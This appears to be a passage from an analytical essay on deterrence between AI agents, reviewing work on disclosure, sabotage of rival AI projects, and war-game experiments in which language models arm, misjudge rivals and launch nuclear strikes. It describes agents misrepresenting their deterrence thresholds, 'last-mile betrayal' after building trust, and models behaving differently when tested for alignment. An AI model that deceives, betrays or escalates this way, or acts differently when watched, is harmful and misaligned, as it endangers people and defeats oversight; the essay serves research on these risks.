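Developers can also run copies of an agent through thousands of invented crises and read its code, which nobody could do with Brezhnev. Such tests could reveal a good deal about its threshold, though Goldstein warns that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their tests, and that researchers have limited insight into how they reach decisions. An inspection might also show a rival where the reserve is and how to destroy it. Soviet leaders kept the weakness of their communications secret to avoid the same risk.

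A developer can change an agent's values in one update by retraining it. States have no close parallel, since a rival could usually assume that the same leaders would want much the same things next month. If the value per unit falls from 1 to 0.25, the reserve needed against the agent rises from 20 to 80, though the agent has gained no weapons. Developers may not intend the change. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites earlier work in which training a negotiating model to maximise its reward destroyed the balance between the two sides' results.

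A rival would then have to keep the larger reserve permanently or check every update. It might also be tempted to attack before the next update. Goldstein observes that rapid shifts in power have often made wars more likely, because a side that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now, and AI capabilities can grow in sudden jumps.

Software can also commit itself more firmly than a government can. If everyone could see that an agent's code would make it retaliate, the perceived probability of retaliation might rise from 0.5 to 1, and a reserve of 10 would then deter as well as a reserve of 20 did before. The danger is that the agent would respond to a false alarm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an automated American missile defence system in Iraq shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system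 but trusted it. If no human could stop an agent, its threat to retaliate would be more believable, but its mistakes would be harder to correct.

### Disclosure, verification and agreed measures

The simplest remedy would be for each agent to disclose how much loss would deter it. But an agent planning an attack has a reason to claim that it is easy to deter. If its true value per unit is 0.25 and it persuades the defender that it is 2, the defender reserves 10. The attacker then expects to lose 1.25 and gain 10.

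An agent that fears extortion has the opposite incentive, to make others believe that losses hardly trouble it so that nobody threatens it. A listener therefore cannot correct for lying by adjusting every claim in the same direction. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the political scientist James Fearon's version of this problem to states competing over AI, where each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it.

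An agent's good record gives others only partial protection against betrayal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and breaks it when the stakes are highest. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses the idea that agents might make commitments based on stated values, but leaves open how to stop them from falsely claiming to have principles.

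Disclosure works better if an agent can prove what it says. Suppose an agent wants its rival to keep a small reserve, because any reserve could also threaten the agent. An agent with a value of 2 would prove it, so that the rival needed a reserve of only 10. The rival would then know that any agent that stayed silent had a value of 1 or 0.25, which would give an agent with a value of 1 a reason to prove its value too. The rival could then conclude that any agent still silent had a value of 0.25.

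The first step in this chain can fail because an agent that proves it is easily hurt also shows that it is a good target for extortion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes research on a partial solution, in which an agent reveals private information only with a guarantee that the other agent will not use it to make the first worse off. Most of this work is still theoretical.

Clifton proposes that developers agree beforehand how their agents will form beliefs in dangerous encounters. The developers could choose a rule for measuring how well a belief fits the data both agents have seen, and the agents would adopt whichever belief scored best. Averaging the beliefs the agents report would not be enough, because a target would understate its belief that a threat was real. One reader commented that developers able to coordinate this closely could deploy a single agent together. That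 objection is fair if developers must agree on every belief the agents hold, but it has less force against a rule that covers only a few kinds of crisis. Rivals might accept such a rule without trusting each other with anything else.

Stastny and colleagues gave agents several acceptable ideas of fairness and let them switch when a partner followed a different one. In their matching game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no idea of fairness in common. But a flexible agent ends up following the rule an inflexible partner prefers, so each developer would like the other to build the flexible agent.

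Rivals could also agree to count things that outsiders can check, such as computer chips or data centres. This would limit the resources available for attack or retaliation, but counting chips, like counting missile launchers, would not show how much loss their owner would accept. The count would be more useful if rivals also gave notice of major updates to their agents and the agents were tested again after each one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulators might restrict the size and frequency of updates to the most important systems, and require pauses when the agents' behaviour passes set limits.

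A defender can also make a correct guess less important by reducing what an attacker could gain. If better security cut the gain from 10 to 2, the reserves needed in the three cases would fall from 80, 20 and 10 to 16, 4 and 2. The largest would still be eight times the smallest, but a defender could cover every case with a reserve of 16 instead of 80.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States may face a similar problem of unclear thresholds before any agents confront one another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain overwhelming dominance through AI far more capable than people, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter such projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. The responses they describe escalate from espionage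 to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the most advanced AI development, doubts that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the suggested trigger, AI research carried out entirely by AI, comes too late and is hard to observe, because automation increases gradually and general improvements in AI also improve its research ability. MIRI also considers the proposal circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to threaten. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raise similar doubts about how well states could see each other's progress.

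In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a threshold need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining how destructive it must be, and no rival has tested them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce a decisive lead, leaving time to act, and they think states could clarify the trigger through talks and small early acts of sabotage. They also stress that sabotage would pre-empt a project rather than avenge an attack, so critics should not judge it by whether a state could retaliate after being struck.

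A vague threat can deter when both sides roughly agree on what is dangerous, as they would about a cyberattack that blacks out a country. But states may disagree about whether a new AI model that speeds up research is a commercial product or a bid for dominance, and an early act of sabotage meant as a warning could be mistaken for the start of a war.

The calculation is even harder because a government threatening sabotage has to guess how much its rival values dominance. Political scientists at RAND objected that a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so the threat adds little. Suppose dominance is worth 1,000 to a government and a failed project costs it 10. If sabotage could only make the project fail, it would have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile. If dominance were worth only 20, about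 67 percent would be enough.

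## What experiments with language models show

Most experiments on how AI agents treat rivals use large language models, programs that developers train first to produce text, using a vast amount of human writing, and then to follow instructions. In some experiments the models play governments in a crisis, and in others they predict what people or other models will do. Models arm and misread their opponents in the crisis games, but the games have no correct figure for how much force would have been enough.

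### Arming in a simulated world

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries. Each day a country could take up to three actions from a list ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model played three opening scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

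In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, language models could take an action that raised a country's military capacity by a point, or disarm and lower it by a point. Average capacity rose steadily with every model in every scenario, including one in which nothing hostile had happened. The models kept arming even though disarmament would have improved a country's political stability and its influence abroad. The researchers speculate that the models equated military spending with security. In one run, GPT-3.5 responded to another country's new nuclear weapons by enlarging its own forces and launching a full nuclear attack to remove the threat.

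Rising totals don't establish the arms-race dynamic that Rivera and colleagues describe, because each country may have wanted a large force whatever its rivals did. Ruling that out would have required a version in which the other countries' forces stayed fixed. The experiment also didn't specify how much force would deter an attack, so there is no way to tell whether the models built too much. The prompts supplied part of the motive for arming by describing some countries as wanting to overturn the world order and others as defending it.

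GPT-3.5 launched nuclear attacks in all three scenarios and GPT-4 in none, though both came from OpenAI. About 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. If one generation or one stage of training changes behaviour that much, results for 2023 models are weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game in which two models can build nuclear weapons from scratch. Models used nuclear weapons in about 78 percent of matches under the later rules, usually after building a uranium economy, a silo and a scout. The paper withdrew an earlier description of this as a "failure of deterrence", because launches in the game are secret and the rules largely explain the result. The models were also building weapons to win, which makes the game a poor test of how much they would build to deter.

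### Forecasts of an opponent's next move

Kenneth Payne of King's College London measured misjudgement more directly in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn a model forecast its opponent's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but did not show the models the scores.

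| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 points | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 points | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 points | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

The scale makes these averages hard to interpret. A formal protest and all-out conventional war are 97 points apart, while a limited nuclear strike and the next step up, a strike on a base in the enemy's homeland, are 125 points apart. Predicting a protest when all-out conventional war follows therefore counts as a smaller error than mistaking one of these nuclear strikes for the other.

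GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint from its opponents, and Gemini expected too much aggression. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was mirror-imaging, or projecting its own reasoning onto its rivals. As evidence, he quotes its verdict that Claude went further than it had announced because of "poor self-calibration", when Claude seems to have done so on purpose. But if models simply expected others to act as they did, Claude should also have overestimated its opponents' aggression, because its own actions were on average at least as aggressive as Gemini's. Its forecasts were almost unbiased. Three models are too few to settle whether mirror-imaging explains the errors.

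The worst mistakes came from expecting a rival to keep acting as it had before. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, its average action score rose from 78 to 200 and it won six of eight. After GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns in one of these games, Gemini forecast that it would launch an all-out conventional attack (100 points) on the 19th. GPT-5.2 was losing and had almost no turns left, and it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725 points).

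These forecasts concern the next action. A model could predict that well for many turns without knowing what loss would make its rival stop.

### Responses to threats

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. After actual nuclear use, it de-escalated 18 percent of the time by one of his counts and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) by another. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents.

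Payne does not report how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, which is needed to support that conclusion. The threats helped if that rate was 15 percent, but they may have made matters worse if it was 40 percent. His rules also penalized retreat by giving territory to the side that took the more escalatory action. In some prompts he warned the models that backing down would drive allies away, and in one he told them that whoever struck first would probably survive. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, but the models may have been following those instructions.

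There is better evidence on how models judged a rival's willingness to retaliate. Payne finds that in games without a deadline, opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 because they expected it to hold back, even when it had the stronger nuclear force. More warheads would probably not have helped GPT-5.2, because its opponents thought retaliation so unlikely. The games did not test whether it would have built more anyway, because Payne set the arsenals at 1,944 and 347 warheads and the models could only lose weapons.

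In a game between two copies of Claude, both reached the nuclear part of the scale by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each model played only one such game, so neither result is much evidence of how copies play each other in general.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne's use of random accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program sometimes replaced it with one up to three steps higher, but never with a lower one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, as Payne acknowledges. The objection mainly weakens claims about how readily models start nuclear wars. It may also affect the forecasting results, since no opponent could have foreseen a random accident.

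### What the prompts and training texts supply

Payne modelled his two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. The briefing described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks. When GPT-5.2 judged Gemini to be erratic, it cited this "leadership profile", so it was partly repeating the prompt. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently under the same briefings. This shows that the briefings did not determine how the models played, but they could still have strongly influenced the forecasts.

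Training texts may have a similar effect. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model that learned from these texts might expect rivals to be more warlike than they are, as Western readers of openly published Soviet textbooks did. But GPT-5.2's forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so the training texts cannot be the whole explanation. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about human leaders.

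The language of the prompt may affect how a model responds. Payne's games were all in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the cultural associations of another language could make a model more restrained. A model may also respond differently when it is being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates.

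*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested language models in a simple conflict game without missiles or national histories. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked a one-sided attack as the best outcome, followed by peace, mutual attack, and finally being attacked while holding back. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each of four versions, 320 in all, with the same model on every side.

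| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |

Nearly all the wars in the basic version began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act, so they reflected what the agents believed or feared at the start, not past hostility. In about half of these wars, or roughly a third of the basic games, only one side attacked, even though both agents were copies of the same model with the same information. An agent that assumed its copy would act the same way would often have been wrong.

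Chupilkin attributes the lower rate of war when agents could exchange messages to signalling and reciprocity. But agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and nearly all the wars in this version also began in the first period, before the agents had read anything from each other. The difference must therefore have come mostly from the prospect of talking.

### Predicting people and other models

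Outside war games, *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and other models with a large set of human decisions. The models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. When asked to infer from a choice what someone wanted, the models reached much the same conclusions as people do.

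In deterrence, this error could leave the defender with too small a force. In the earlier example, the attacker would gain 10, and a reserve of 20 was just enough to deter it. If the attacker overestimates its gain by half, the defender needs a reserve of 30.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested what models believe about each other. In the game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random and average 50, the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Kim told 28 models that they were playing against humans, other AI models or AI models "like you", and ran each version 50 times per model, for 4,200 trials. Most of the advanced models guessed about 20 against humans. Twelve typically guessed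 0 when told that their opponents were AI.

The opponents were imaginary, so Kim's results show what the models believed, not whether they were right. The guesses can still be scored against each other. The 28 models guessed 8.6 on average against "other AI models", so if they all played each other, the winning guess would be about 5.8. If a model played copies of itself, the winning guess would be two-thirds of its average guess against AIs "like you".

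| Model | Typical guess against other AIs (5.8 would win) | Typical guess against AIs "like you" | Winning guess among its copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 11 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 30.3 |

By this measure, 25 of the 28 models came closer to the winning guess among their copies than in the mixed field. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the exceptions. GPT-5 was almost exactly right about its copies but overestimated how well models in general reason. But the phrase "other AI models" is vague. If GPT-5 interpreted it as only the twelve models that typically guessed 0, the winning guess for that group would have been about 1, and GPT-5's error would have been small.

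Studies disagree about whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that models generally estimated their own answers better than other models could. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds no consistent advantage, and in its tests a stronger model, Qwen, explained a Llama model's behaviour better than Llama did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the view that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that each model resembles itself most. This might reconcile the two findings, since similarity and general ability could both help. A strong agent might then understand a weaker rival much better than the rival understands it.

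*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models describe themselves in generic terms, and that more capable models do no better. A rival might therefore give a useless answer about what would deter it, even if it had no reason to lie.

Models from different developers also behave differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that they were most alike in games of pure competition. Mirror-imaging would then mislead them most where cooperation is possible. Deterrence is partly such a case, because both sides gain from avoiding a fight. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) also found differences in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which betrayal is the better choice in any single round but both players do better if neither betrays. OpenAI's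 models tended to cooperate, while Gemini gave more weight to how long the game would last, though both were presumably trained on the same literature.

More reasoning does not necessarily make a language model better at strategy. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), models built to reason at length did well in games with a solution they could calculate, but fell behind when they had to adapt to a particular opponent. An agent estimating how much retaliatory force would deter a rival also has to adapt to a particular opponent.

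### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have compared a model's estimate of how much force would deter its rival with the amount that actually would. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation, but it measures models' tendencies in those scenarios rather than the accuracy of such estimates.

A direct test would give each agent a stock of resources and a task that earns points. The experimenter would privately set what each unit of resources is worth to each agent, for example 0.25, 1 or 2 points, and how much a successful attack would gain. The agents would watch each other in small disputes and estimate how much expected loss would deter their rival. They would then decide how many units to hold in reserve instead of using them on the task, and whether to attack. Neutral wording would keep the agents from drawing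 on Cold War literature, and a second version with missiles and superpowers would show how much the wording matters.

Assigning points tells an agent what to want, but GPT-5.2's restraint suggests that habits from training can override a game's incentives. The experimenter would therefore also have to measure each agent's actual threshold by giving copies of it the chance to attack rivals with reserves of many sizes, then finding the smallest reserve at which attacks become rare. This would take many runs, because an agent that attacks 3 percent of the time would still make no attacks in about one of every 21 sets of 100 runs.

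The main result would be the ratio of force built to force needed, which splits into two parts:

**force built ÷ force needed = (estimated need ÷ force needed) × (force built ÷ estimated need)**

The first part is the agent's error about its rival, and the second is the margin it adds for safety. In the invented results below, three agents each build six times what they need.

| Agent | Force needed | Agent's estimate of the need | Force built | Error | Margin |
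|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 60 | 1 | 6 |

Better information about the rival could save B 50 units but would save C nothing. To check this, the experimenter could tell some agents the rival's true threshold and see how much they still overbuild. Raising the penalty for being attacked should increase the margin without changing the estimate. If the experimenter enlarges the rival's visible reserve without changing its threshold or its ability to destroy the agent's reserve, any extra force the agent builds is a reaction to the reserve's size alone.

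The same design can detect mirror-imaging. If the experimenter randomly assigns how much each agent values its resources, and the agents know this, an agent can't infer its rival's value from its own. Agents that value their resources highly should then make the same estimates, on average, of how easily the rival can be deterred as agents that hardly value them. If they consistently expect the rival to be easier to deter, they are assuming it shares their values. Repeating the test with copies of one model, with different models from one developer and with models from several developers would show whether mirror-imaging is worse between less similar models.
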